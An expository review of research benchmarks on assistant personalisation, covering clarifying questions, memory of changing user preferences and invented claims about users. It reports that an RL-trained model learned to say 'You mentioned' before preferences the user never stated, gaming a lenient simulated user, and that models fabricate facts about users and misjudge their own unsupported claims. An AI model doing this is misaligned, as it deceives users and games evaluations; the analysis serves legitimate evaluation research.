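The paper's main comparison is between CAPE, which scored 80.8, and reinforcement learning, which scored 68.5. A more revealing comparison is with giving everyone the average profile and asking no questions, which scored 75.5. This baseline beat the model trained by reinforcement learning on three of the four tasks, and CAPE's five questions added only about five points to it.

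If a perfectly informed response is worth 1 point more than a generic one, those five questions are together worth about 0.05 points on average. They would be worth asking only if the inconvenience of answering each one were less than about 0.01 points. Users with unusual tastes may gain a good deal more.

The choice of questions hardly mattered either. On the judge's five-point scale, picking questions at random scored only about 0.01 points lower than the best selection method. Inferring other preferences from each answer did matter. When the researchers removed the links between preferences, asking questions improved on the average profile only very slowly.

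Language models invented both the users CAPE learned from and those it was tested on, so the links between preferences may be neater than in real people. The profile also gives the answering model preferences that the user never expressed, under a heading that presents them as gathered from a conversation with her. The rule about neutral defaults therefore stops the answering model from making its own guesses, but not from using those already in the profile. A run that passed on only the preferences the user had confirmed would show how much of the 80.8 came from her own answers.

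The model trained by reinforcement learning failed in a different way. On the mathematics problems, it asked every user the same questions, whatever they answered. In another version, with a more talkative simulated user, the model learned to open its questions with "You mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never mentioned. The simulated user accepted these false claims instead of correcting them. A designer who trains a model this way should therefore check that the simulated user rejects false claims about what it has said.

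CAPE always asks five questions, so its results do not show whether an assistant can tell when to stop asking. Before each question, CAPE could use its belief about the user to estimate how much the answer would improve the response, and ask only if the improvement was worth more than c.

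## Measuring whether the assistant remembers and updates what it was told

Once a user has mentioned a preference, the assistant has to find it in the history, use it, and notice when it no longer holds. A wrong booking alone does not show which step failed.

### Four causes of the same wrong booking

If a user wants mild food on Friday and the assistant books a Sichuan restaurant, any of four failures could have caused the booking.

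| Failure | What happened before the booking | How a designer can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Never told | She never mentioned food, so the assistant picked a popular place | Check the dated record of what she expressed |
| Told but not retrieved | She said she likes mild food, but the memory system's search did not return the remark | Inspect the text the model received, or add the remark and run the test again |
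| Retrieved but not used | The model had the remark in its prompt and chose by star rating anyway | Ask the model what she likes, then compare the answer with the booking |
| Used after it had changed | She once said she loved Sichuan food and has since mentioned an ulcer | Offer the old preference as an option and count how often the model picks it |

If she never mentioned food, the assistant's memory did not fail. The other failures each need a different fix, so a single accuracy figure is of little use to someone trying to improve the system. The middle two are also hard to tell apart when a model reads the whole history instead of searching it, because the remark is already in its prompt.

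Two benchmarks from 2025, PrefEval and PersonaMem, were the starting point for this work. PrefEval tested whether models follow preferences across up to 100,000 tokens of conversation, but its preferences never change. PersonaMem added user profiles that develop over several sessions. It tested both recall and behaviour but, as *Know It, Act on It* points out, on different preferences. It therefore could not show whether a model that failed to act on a preference had remembered it.

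### Remembering how a user wants to be helped

*Why Bother Me Again?*, published in October 2026, tests whether an assistant remembers preferences about its own conduct, such as whether it should ask before sending a message. It covers 14 such preferences, each with two or three possible settings. A user can want different settings at work and in personal life, so each user has 28 preferences in total.

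Each of four simulated users has 99 sessions over four months. In 94 of them, the assistant carries out a task with tools such as email and a calendar, and the user reacts to how it behaves. The other five replay a fixed transcript in which something goes wrong and the user changes one preference.

Each live session leads to a point where the assistant has to choose how to behave, and the user reveals its preference only in response to that choice. In one session, the assistant texted someone without being asked, and the user replied that anything going to other people needed the user's approval first. When the assistant chooses well, the user says what it found useful, so good choices also provide evidence of the user's preferences. Most preferences come up in three live sessions. Those that change come up in three sessions before the change and two after it.

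Some of these reactions leave little to infer. The complaint about the text message almost states the rule, and every change event ends with the user stating the new rule in its own words. The benchmark therefore tests whether an assistant remembers and applies feedback, but gives little evidence of whether it can detect a change the user never mentions.

The researchers based this benchmark's users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, whom a model may know from its training. This is another possible leak, so they replaced the names and places and tested whether models could still guess the preferences. Models predicted 53.2% of the settings correctly when given a character's identity and 46.4% when given the anonymous profile, which is almost the same as with no information (46.2%) and close to random picks (45.2%).

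To test memory, the researchers run 28 short sessions per user at the end of the four months, one for each preference, and five more just before the change events. Each session starts from a saved copy of the assistant's memory, without the raw conversations. The assistant must state which setting it is choosing, so the researchers can score its choice separately from its behaviour. They then discard the session so that the assistant can't use anything it learned there in another test.

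The table gives averages over four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The second column covers preferences that differ between work and personal life, and the third covers preferences that changed. In each of these columns, the assistant gets credit only if it is right both times.

| Memory | Right setting at the end | Right at work and in personal life | Right before and after a change |
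|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| One file, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 (search over extracted facts) | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS (search over stored memories) | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Oracle condition | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Assistants did no better with the three search-based systems than with no memory. Two models read a sample of the text that the assistants had received before choosing. The text contained an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases with the search-based systems, against 60 of 111 with the file. In one case, all the systems had stored a user's objection to an unprompted reminder, but only the file gave it to the assistant. The searches use the user's latest message as the query, and a message about a task tends to match earlier messages about tasks rather than complaints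 about how the assistant handled them.

The assistant also has problems using the file after retrieval. Suppose it chose correctly 99% of the time when an applicable preference was in its prompt, as in the oracle condition, and 49.6% of the time otherwise. With the preference present in 54% of cases, it would score about 76%, but it scored 59.2%. Part of the gap probably arises because the oracle condition states and defines the required setting, while a note in a file may be vague. Still, the assistant seems to have made poor use of a good deal of usable information.

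One cause is that the file often does not record where a preference applies. In 26.9% of the cases where work and personal preferences differed, the assistant used one context's preference in both, compared with 6.0% when it had no memory. One user wanted to handle personal errands one at a time, but wanted everything at work organised in one reply. The file recorded the preference about errands as a general rule, and three of the four models then followed it at work.

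The file's score of 25.4% on changed preferences may be little better than guessing. Random picks would be right both before and after a change in 25% of cases for a preference with two settings and 11% for one with three. The file's score is more than twice the score without memory, but the score without memory was bound to be low, because an assistant that always behaves the same way can never be right both times.

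The assistant sometimes chose the correct setting but did not follow it in its reply. For five of the settings, including terse answers and replies without reasons, the oracle condition raised correct choices from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that a judge rated as following the setting rose only from 24% to 59%. In one example, the assistant chose to leave out its reasoning and then added a section listing three reasons. A better memory cannot fix this, because the model already had the right preference.

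The size of the file's advantage is uncertain because there were only four users. Averaged over the four models, the advantage was about 20 points for one user, 10 for another and between 4 and 5 for each of the other two. The paper reports an average advantage of 9.6 points, with an interval of 3.9 to 15.6 that accounts for variation between test sessions but not for the choice of users.

### Knowing a preference and acting on it

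*Know It, Act on It*, published in July 2026, tests whether a model can recall a preference and whether it acts on that same preference. It runs the two tests in separate sessions for each of 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented people. The "Know" test is a direct question, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" test is a request for which the preference matters, such as help with planning a spring picnic. Without any history, the models passed fewer than 3% of the Know tests, so they could rarely guess the answers.

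The user reveals each preference in one of three ways. In the explicit version, the user states it. In the incidental version, it appears as a detail in an unrelated request, such as asking the assistant to polish an email that mentions a lot of sneezing. In the inferential version, the whole conversation is about a closely related topic, but the user never names the preference.

For the inferential version, the researchers gave the writer model a "one step of reasoning" test: a perceptive reader must be able to infer the core of the preference from the conversation. Their example is a family history of diabetes on the mother's side. A user passes the test by saying that her mother has been nagging her about sugar since starting metformin, a diabetes drug. Only asking for low-sugar recipes would fail, because it tells the reader nothing about the mother.

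This rule is useful for any benchmark with hints because it specifies how much evidence the assistant must receive. But the paper does not report checking whether readers of the finished conversations could make the inference. The rule also did not cover the incidental versions, which came from PersonaMem-v2. In the published excerpt for a pollen allergy, the user talks of lingering in the house and taking a pipe out only on cooler evenings. Few readers would infer an allergy from this, so unless the full conversation is clearer, the assistant was never told about it.

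This may partly explain why models recalled incidental preferences least often. A passing detail is also easier to miss than the main subject of a conversation. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, for example, passed 99.3% of the Know tests after an explicit statement, 80.4% after an inferential conversation and 49.0% after an incidental one.

The main measure is the utilisation rate, the share of preferences passing the Know test that also pass the Act test. If a model recalls 80 preferences out of 100 and acts on 40 of those, its rate is 50%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best of the 16 systems, averaging about two-thirds over the three versions. GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, averaged 16.3% when it read the whole history and 54.6% when it used Mem0, a memory system that condensed conversations into short facts.

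The Act test probably understates utilisation. A judge compares the assistant's reply with one from the same model without memory, and passes the assistant only if its reply takes the preference into account in a way that the other does not. If the model without memory already suggests an indoor picnic in case of pollen, the assistant can give an equally suitable answer and still fail.

Passing the Know test also doesn't show that the memory system retrieved the preference for the Act test. A note about allergies is easier to find when the user asks about allergies than when they ask for a picnic spot. To separate these failures, the researchers reran the 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They included the original conversation in the prompt in one run and stated the preference outright in another.

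| What made the assistant pass | What the paper calls the failure | All cases | After an explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original conversation | Retrieval | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| Only the stated preference | Comprehension | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Neither | Application | 16.2% | 16.5% |

In at least 84% of these cases, then, GPT-4o-mini could act on the preference when given it in a convenient form. The 53.0% labelled "comprehension" shows how often the model struggled with a raw conversation. This may differ from what went wrong in the original run, where Mem0 gave the model extracted facts.

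Whether an assistant is less likely to act on the health and therapy preferences it recalls seems to depend on the model. *Know It, Act on It* concludes that these preferences consistently have the lowest utilisation, which is true of most of the systems built on GPT-4o-mini. But in the paper's detailed results, Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on 71.3% of the health preferences it recalled and 71.2% of the therapy ones, against 57.1% to 67.0% for the other kinds.

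### How often models relied on an outdated preference

In HorizonBench, the assistant must find a preference in months of conversation and notice whether a life event has changed it. In the version dated 19 November 2026, Li and colleagues report results for 25 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the right reply 52.8% of the time, and the average was 26.3%. All of these models are now old, and the filter pushes scores down, so comparisons within the benchmark are more informative than the absolute figures.

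Li and colleagues make two such comparisons. First, when models answered questions about changed preferences wrongly, they picked the old preference 29.2% of the time. Errors spread evenly across the four wrong options would give 25%. Second, accuracy was on average 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and every model scored lower on the changed ones.

The first effect is small in practice. The models got about 75% of the changed-preference questions wrong, and the excess is 4.2% of those errors, or about 3 extra outdated answers per 100 such questions.

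The average also doesn't show the large difference between the models that wrote the conversations. The table gives the results of the same calculation for each part of the benchmark and for several variants.

| Questions | Average accuracy | Errors that chose the old preference | Extra outdated answers per 100 changed-preference questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 29.2% | 3 |
| Written by Gemini 3 Flash | 26.0% | 24.6% | 0 |
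| Written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9% | 25.7% | Less than 1 |
| Written by o3 | 27.0% | 38.2% | 10 |
| Written by o3, preferences reworded as outright statements | 27.9% | 49.7% | 18 |
| Written by o3, preferences reworded as faint hints | 26.4% | 58.8% | 25 |
| Variant with 0–14 days since the user last expressed the preference | 30.6% | 47.7% | 17 |
| Variant with the looser filter | 38.9% | 54.3% | 18 |

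Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote three-quarters of the questions, and on those the tested models had almost no tendency to pick the old preference. The tendency was strong on the questions o3 wrote and in the variants. It is hard to say which result is more representative. Li and colleagues describe the failure as holding across all conditions, which is fair for the variants but overlooks how much the result depended on which model wrote the questions.

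The 25% benchmark for errors is also doubtful, because it assumes that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to choose any of the four wrong options. The strict filter makes that unlikely, because every question it keeps has at least one wrong option that models chose when they lacked the full history. Models may choose those options instead of the old preference, which would explain why the old preference's share of errors rose so much under the looser filter. Running every model without the history, as suggested earlier, would also show how often models choose the old preference without having read about it.

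The rewording results are also puzzling, because both clearer and fainter wording made models choose the old preference more often. Li and colleagues suggest that outright statements make the old preference more noticeable, while hints make the new one harder to infer. Both explanations are plausible, but the rewriting itself may also have had an effect, whatever the style.

The models got 72% of questions about unchanged preferences wrong, compared with 75% for changed preferences, so most of the difficulty does not come from preferences changing. Stating the preference in plain words raised average accuracy on unchanged preferences in the o3 questions only from 28.9% to 29.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 54.4% to 62.3%, so finding and recognising the preference was an obstacle for the strongest model. For many of the others, the low scores may be due more to the filter and the answer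 options than to memory.

### Giving models only the relevant conversations

Li and colleagues used 200 of the changed-preference questions to test separately whether a model can find the evidence and whether it can use it. They tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, with different versions of the history.

One version kept only the conversations where the user expressed the old preference, the conversation about the life event, and any later conversations where she expressed the new preference. This cut the typical history from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. Another version added one sentence from the user to the conversation about the event, saying that her preference had changed and what it now was. In a third version, each model wrote notes of up to 400 words on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preference, and then answered from its notes.

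| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra: right | GPT-6 Astra: chose old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: right | Gemini 4 Argon: chose old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |
| Its own notes | 21.5% | 35.0% | 42.0% | 31.5% |

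Removing more than 95% of the text did not help either model, so finding the evidence in a long history was not the main problem for these questions. When the models were given only the relevant conversations, choosing the old preference accounted for just over half of each model's errors, far above 25%.

The added sentence raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and Gemini's by 11 (3 to 19). To check whether the sentence's content mattered, Li and colleagues replaced it on 195 of the questions with an irrelevant remark about clearing out an email inbox. The remark barely changed GPT-6 Astra's score, as expected, but raised Gemini's by 4.6 points, to 62.6%. Gemini scored 68.2% when the user stated the change, so telling it the new preference may have added only about 6 points.

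GPT-6 Astra still chose wrongly 51% of the time and Gemini 31%, although the user had just stated the answer. In about half of those errors, the model chose the old preference, which was still in the conversations, often more than once. The model had both statements, but followed the older one or gave the newer one too little weight.

The rest must have other causes, such as the unclear answer options and the filter that tends to keep questions whose right answer looks unattractive, both described earlier.

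Unclear life events explain only some of the errors. On 42 questions, all three human annotators agreed on the new preference. Even when the user stated the change, GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, answered only 57.1% of these questions correctly, and Gemini answered 83.3%.

Two more runs would help explain this. The first would give the model the new preference and remove the conversations about the old one, as in a true oracle condition. Any remaining errors would come from the options or from the model's general tendencies. The second would ask the model what the user now prefers before showing it the replies, as in the Know test. If the model named the right preference but still picked the wrong reply, the error would not be a failure of memory.

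### Why search and notes made things worse

In a separate test on all 2,484 changed-preference questions, Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten turns chosen by a search method. Accuracy fell for all five models they tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%, depending on the search method. The full history averages about 4,300 turns, so some of the loss may be because the models received so little of it.

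But the searches also looked for text that resembled the request, so they usually missed the conversation about the life event. BM25, a standard method that ranks text by shared words, found it for 18.5% of the questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. In the dinner example, a search for "table for dinner on Friday" will match old conversations about restaurants, but not one in which the user describes a visit to the doctor. Searches based on similarity of meaning did no better. With all of these methods, answers that relied on the old preference made up between 37% and 47% of errors.

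Mem0 partly avoids this problem because it extracts facts as the conversations arrive. It scored 19.9% with GPT-4.1 answering the questions, about the same as the 19.3% GPT-4.1 scored with the full history. Both scores are so low that comparing them reveals little about Mem0.

The note-taking result is more informative. The two models took notes on only the relevant conversations, with instructions to look for changes, but did worse using those notes than reading the conversations directly. Gemini's score fell by 16 points. A model writes its notes before it sees the question, so it may record the ulcer without working out what it means for dinner, or record the love of Sichuan food as a lasting fact. When it answers, it can no longer check the original conversations.

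Newer systems try to keep more of this information. *Reglos* (2026), a memory agent published in November, keeps a record for each user that it adds to but never edits, including how the user's preferences change. This should prevent a new preference from erasing the old one or being confused with it. The system still has to recognise a change before it can record it, and recognising the change is the difficult part in HorizonBench.

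### When the user never expressed the new preference

In 109 of the 200 questions, the life event is the only evidence of the change. These questions are hard to reconcile with the information constraint, because the tested model can answer them correctly only by acting on a preference the user has not expressed.

Treating the life event as evidence reconciles the two. The user mentioned the ulcer, so an assistant that books a restaurant with mild food is inferring the new preference from something it was told. The test is fair only if the event points clearly enough to that preference. Otherwise, it again penalises the assistant for not knowing something nobody told it.

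The best available evidence on this comes from the human annotators, who worked on a different sample of 60 questions. The human figures are the share of questions on which at least two of the three annotators chose the intended preference.

| | Life event is the only evidence | User also expressed the new preference later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, relevant conversations | 20.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, change also stated | 46.8% | 51.6% |
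| Gemini 4 Argon, relevant conversations | 51.4% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, change also stated | 63.3% | 75.8% |
| Annotators | 83.3% (36 questions) | 91.7% (24 questions) |

The annotators did much better, but they had an easier task. They knew which preference was at issue and its old value, and they chose among five short descriptions, such as "step-by-step action plan". The models had to work out which preference mattered, read several conversations that supported the old one, and choose among five full replies. The annotators' score also came from a majority vote, which evens out individual mistakes. With 36 questions, their true rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 92%. The 32-point gap between them and Gemini therefore does not measure how much worse the model is at making the inference.

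Comparing each model's scores with and without the stated change gives a better estimate. GPT-6 Astra answered 46.8% of the 109 questions correctly when the user stated the change and 20.2% when it had to infer the change, a drop of more than half. Gemini fell from 63.3% to 51.4%, a drop of about a fifth. Gemini's result suggests that a current model can often infer a preference the user has never expressed, at least when choosing from a list. The short input also left fewer places where a leak could have supplied the answer, though nobody has checked the included conversations for leaks.

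For about one question in six, most annotators did not choose the intended preference, even with the event in front of them and little else to consider. A model that disagrees with the answer key on those questions may be reasoning as sensibly as one that agrees. The writer model's instructions required an event that would plausibly change the preference, but did not require that a reader could work out the new one. A designer could apply the rule from *Know It, Act on It* here and keep only the events from which people reach the new preference in one step. It is easy to infer that someone with an ulcer will want mild food, but much less obvious that a woman who runs for city council will stop wanting stories when she needs emotional support.

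Where the new preference is unclear, a designer can still test whether the assistant notices that the old one is in doubt. *STALE* (Li et al., 2026) studies "implicit conflict", in which new information invalidates an old memory without explicitly contradicting it. One of its tests checks whether the model recognises that the old information no longer holds, and another checks whether it applies the new information. An assistant that asked, "Is Sichuan still all right with your ulcer?" would show that it had noticed the conflict, without having to guess what the user wants instead. HorizonBench has no such option, so it cannot give credit for noticing the conflict.

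Recognising doubt also matters when preferences change gradually. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 interests in records of what real users engaged with. Users kept returning to 77% of these interests, while 13% faded. People may stop clicking on something for reasons other than taste, so these records don't measure preference directly. But when an interest fades, there may be no event to remember and no new preference to infer, and the most an assistant can do is rely less on the old one.

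## Measuring what the assistant does when it lacks evidence

A user may ask an assistant to book a restaurant table for Friday when it has little evidence of what she wants. It can ask her, offer her a choice, or act as if it knew her preferences.

### A claim can be true without being supported

Suppose the assistant tells a user, "Since you love Sichuan food, try the place on Mill Street." She may well love Sichuan food, but the claim is supported only if something she has conveyed to the assistant is evidence for it.

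| | True: she likes Sichuan food | False: she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported:** she has said she nearly always goes for it | Knowledge | A reasonable mistake, if her taste has changed and she has given no sign of it |
| **Unsupported:** food has never come up | A lucky guess | An invention that is also wrong |

A judge that compares claims only with the hidden profile gives full marks to everything in the "true" column, including lucky guesses. It also gives a reasonable mistake the same low score as a false claim that the assistant made up.

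One remedy is to penalise wrong claims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that saying "I don't know" is never the best policy when it scores no better than a wrong answer. It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). If half of all users like Sichuan food, guessing that a particular user likes it scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so the assistant does better to say "I don't know", which scores 0.

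This penalty does not deter guesses based on a stereotype that is usually right. In the earlier example of users from Chengdu, 80% of whom like Sichuan food, guessing from the home town still scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. To catch such guesses, the judge has to check whether a claim is supported by evidence as well as whether it is true.

### How often models invent facts about a user

*The Personalization Mirage*, published in August 2026, does check the evidence. Its benchmark has 150 invented people, each with a profile of 15 attributes such as occupation, diet and living situation. The assistant receives only three facts about each person. For example, it is told that one man works as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over his coffee.

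The assistant then carries out six tasks for that person. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as the judge, extracts every claim the reply makes about the user and gives it one of four labels:

- **Grounded:** it restates something the user said.
- **Reasonable:** it goes one common-sense step further. Someone who reports watching anime until 4am might be a night owl.
- **Stereotype:** it relies on a group the user belongs to. A software engineer must have a modern, functional apartment.
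- **Fabricated:** it has no basis at all. The climber with the cat is looking for a partner who shares his passion for adventure.

The last two labels count as unsupported even when the claim matches the hidden profile, so a lucky guess earns no credit. The judge also marks whether each claim is true, but the paper does not report the two sets of labels together, so we can't tell how many of the unsupported claims were true.

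The researchers tested 12 models and collected 143,616 claims. The share of unsupported claims averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. This share varied more between tasks than between models. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes.

| What the user asks for | Grounded claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the user's home | 15.0% | 57.8% |
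| A letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 48.2% |
| What stresses the user most | 22.0% | 39.8% |
| A weekend itinerary | 26.0% | 38.7% |
| A dating profile | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| A birthday gift idea | 40.0% | 27.0% |

A third of the invented people fit common stereotypes, and another third defy them. One of the latter is a male kindergarten teacher who knits and deadlifts 500 pounds. All 12 models made more unsupported claims about the people who fit stereotypes (44.8% on average) than about those who defy them (37.0%). The models never saw the full profiles, so they were probably reacting to the three facts they were given, which in the teacher's case make a stereotype harder to apply. The judge did see the profiles, but if this had affected its judgments, it would probably have accepted stereotyped claims more readily when they were true, which would have produced the opposite result.

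### Whether the prompts invite invention

The system prompt in these tests tells the model to "be specific and personalized". The user then asks it to describe "what you think my apartment/home looks like", or to write a letter of recommendation and "make it convincing". These requests are hard to fulfil from three casual facts without making something up.

The request about the user's home openly asks for a guess. The benchmark counts "As a software engineer, your apartment probably has a modern, functional design" as a stereotype, even though the answer is fairly honest in giving its basis and saying "probably". The judge also counts claims that the task presupposes. For example, when a user asks for a weekend itinerary, the claim that she is planning a weekend trip counts as fabricated unless one of the three facts mentions travel. The researchers accept that the rates for such tasks are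 therefore an upper bound.

The home descriptions and recommendation letters accounted for just over half of the unsupported claims. Without those two tasks, the overall rate would fall from 41.8% to about 34%. In the gift task, which is closest to what people ordinarily ask of an assistant, 27.0% of claims were unsupported under the same system prompt.

The researchers didn't measure how much the prompts matter, which they could have done by repeating the tasks without the instruction to be specific, and again with an invitation to say what the model didn't know. The results show that models readily invent details when a prompt pushes them to be personal, but they don't show that two-fifths of what an assistant normally says about its user is invented.

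An assistant that made only grounded claims and reasonable inferences could still personalise its answers, for example by suggesting climbing equipment to a climber. About a quarter of the claims were grounded, and roughly another third were reasonable inferences, which also count as acceptable under the benchmark. The paper also argues that eliminating unsupported claims would mean eliminating personalisation, because so few claims were grounded, but this leaves out the reasonable inferences.

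### Whether a model can check its own claims

After each task, the model that wrote the reply also listed its own claims and sorted them under the same four labels. Qwen3-8B classed only 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, while the judge's figure for it was 48.7%, the highest. Kimi K2.5 classed 58.2% of its claims as unsupported, compared with the judge's 43.1%.

Across the 12 models, the two rates had a rank correlation of −0.60, so models that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them. The researchers call this a "self-monitoring inversion" but describe it as exploratory, since the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. The correlation also shrinks to −0.10 without the three models that reported the lowest rates (Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash). The evidence for an inversion is therefore weak, but a low self-reported rate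 is clearly not a sign that a model is trustworthy.

Self-checks were more useful for comparing replies by the same model. When one reply had an above-median share of unsupported claims and the other had a below-median share, the model's own audit ranked them correctly between 58% and 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of this success may come from differences between tasks. An audit would also beat chance if it only distinguished tasks that require more guesswork, such as describing a home, from those that require less, such as choosing a gift.

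The researchers also asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts and why. Only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences were incorrect, and the paper concludes that models know which claims are unwarranted but make them anyway. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it compares a rate of false claims (a column in the table above) with a rate of unsupported ones (a row).

An invented claim can do more damage once the assistant stores it. In a pilot with two fictional users, the models updated a memory profile over eight rounds of conversation, and GPT-5.5 finished with an average of 125 inferred attributes. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt caused some of this growth, because it told models to keep entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. Still, a benchmark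 that reads an assistant's memory needs to record which entries the user expressed, so that an early guess isn't later mistaken for evidence.

### What people prefer when the evidence is weak

Dey and colleagues (October 2026) studied what an assistant should do instead of making unsupported claims. They distinguish three states of evidence. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing has contradicted it, uncertain if the user has only hinted at it or been ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has overturned it.

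They also distinguish five ways to respond. For each of the 500 dialogues in their study, described earlier, three annotators chose between replies written to follow different strategies. The table adds the annotators' choices for uncertain preferences.

| Strategy | Dinner example | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | "The Sichuan place has a table at 7:00." | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
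| Ask | "What would you like to eat?" | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Confirm | "Do you still like Sichuan food?" | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Hedge | "There's a Sichuan place and a milder Cantonese one." | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Recalibrate | "With your ulcer, I'll look for somewhere mild instead." | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

People rarely wanted the assistant to act on an uncertain preference, but they had no clear favourite among asking, confirming and hedging. The researchers used these counts to define the acceptable strategies for each state. When the preference is established, only acting on it is acceptable. When it is uncertain, the assistant may ask, confirm or hedge. When it has been revised, the assistant may do anything except act on the old preference.

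The annotators may have favoured the assistant's questions more than real users would, because they were reading someone else's conversation and didn't have to stop and reply.

### Eight models that usually acted anyway

Dey and colleagues then built a benchmark of 25,006 user turns from 250 invented people and tested eight models on it in two ways. In one test, the model wrote its own reply, and a panel of three other models identified its main strategy. In the other, the model picked one of four prepared replies, two of which were acceptable. The table shows how often each model's strategy was acceptable.

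| Model | Own reply: established | Own reply: uncertain | Own reply: revised | Picked: uncertain | Picked: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 62% | 68% | 90% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 45% | 66% | 87% | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 | 89% | 39% | 56% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85% | 35% | 52% | 84% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 29% | 38% | 81% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 48% | 79% | 80% |
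| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 28% | 31% | 77% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 22% | 24% | 75% | 76% |
| Average | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% |

When the models wrote their own replies, acting was the main strategy in 59% of replies under uncertainty and 52% after a revision. The models could usually identify a better reply when shown one.

The gap between writing an acceptable reply and picking one is real but probably smaller than it looks. Two of the four prepared replies are acceptable, so a random pick would be acceptable half the time. The prepared replies were also unusually easy to tell apart, because the benchmark keeps a turn only if a model playing the user ranks both acceptable replies above both bad ones.

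A separate run gives better evidence that the difficulty lies in choosing a strategy. When the researchers told the models which strategy to use, the models' replies were acceptable at least 93% of the time in every state. The simulated user also accepted more replies, with acceptance under uncertainty rising from 44.4% to 58.7%.

The averages should be compared with that of an assistant that hedges in every reply, which would score 0% on established preferences and 100% in the other two states, for an average of 66.7%. Only GPT-5.4, with 73%, did better. A model's average is therefore weak evidence of whether it adapts to the evidence it has, and a benchmark like this should always report the three states separately.

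The "revised" label can conflict with the information constraint. The benchmark applies this label when the user's true preference no longer matches what she once stated, and "none" is one of the settings for how openly she signals the change. If she gives no sign, acting on her last statement is the reasonable mistake from the first table, but the benchmark would mark it as a failure. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

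In one published example, a woman who usually books three-star hotels says of a reunion weekend, "we might push the boat out a bit. Not decided." By the next session, the benchmark labels her preference as revised, although the excerpt contains no firmer sign of a change. The label does little harm here, because the assistant should not act on an uncertain preference either. Human annotators picked an acceptable reply 92% of the time on a sample of 500 turns, so most of the labels must be reasonably clear from the conversation.

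### Why prompting failed and what training changed

Dey and colleagues tried five ways to improve the replies without training the models. The table gives the average change in acceptable replies, in percentage points.

| Method | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the five strategies and when to use them | −0.8 | +3.0 | +3.5 |
| State whether each preference is established, uncertain or revised | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
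| Ask the model to reason about the evidence first | −1.5 | +2.7 | +3.4 |
| Give three worked examples | −3.4 | +3.5 | +4.7 |
| Write five replies and keep the best | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

These changes are tiny compared with the 46-point drop between established and uncertain preferences. Explanations, reasoning and examples mostly made the models hedge more in every state, which helped when hedging was right but hurt otherwise. Most surprisingly, giving the models the correct state of each preference (second row) made almost no difference, so failing to notice the uncertainty can't have been the main problem.

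Measurements of internal activity in four open models support the same conclusion. A simple classifier could use this activity to identify the state of the evidence 80.5% of the time (chance is 33.3%) and the strategy the model was about to use 70.0% of the time (chance is 20%). But the activity patterns for evidence and strategy were almost unrelated, and strengthening or removing the evidence pattern barely changed the replies. The models seem to have represented uncertainty about a preference without using that information to choose a strategy.

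The researchers therefore trained the four models to connect the two. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded good final replies, raised the average share of acceptable strategies from 48.0% to 55.5%. They then added a reward based on the model's internal activity over the first eight tokens of its reply. A classifier converts this activity into P, the probability of each of the five strategies. If Q is the mix of strategies that the annotators chose for the same state of evidence, the added reward is:

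r = −KL(P ‖ Q)

KL measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical, so the reward is highest when the model favours each strategy as often as people did. Training with this reward raised the average to 65.5%, and a variant reached 66.5%. The simulated user's acceptance rate rose from 43.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 48.0%, or 48.8% with the variant. The test used people who were not in the training data, so the results did not come simply from memorising particular users.

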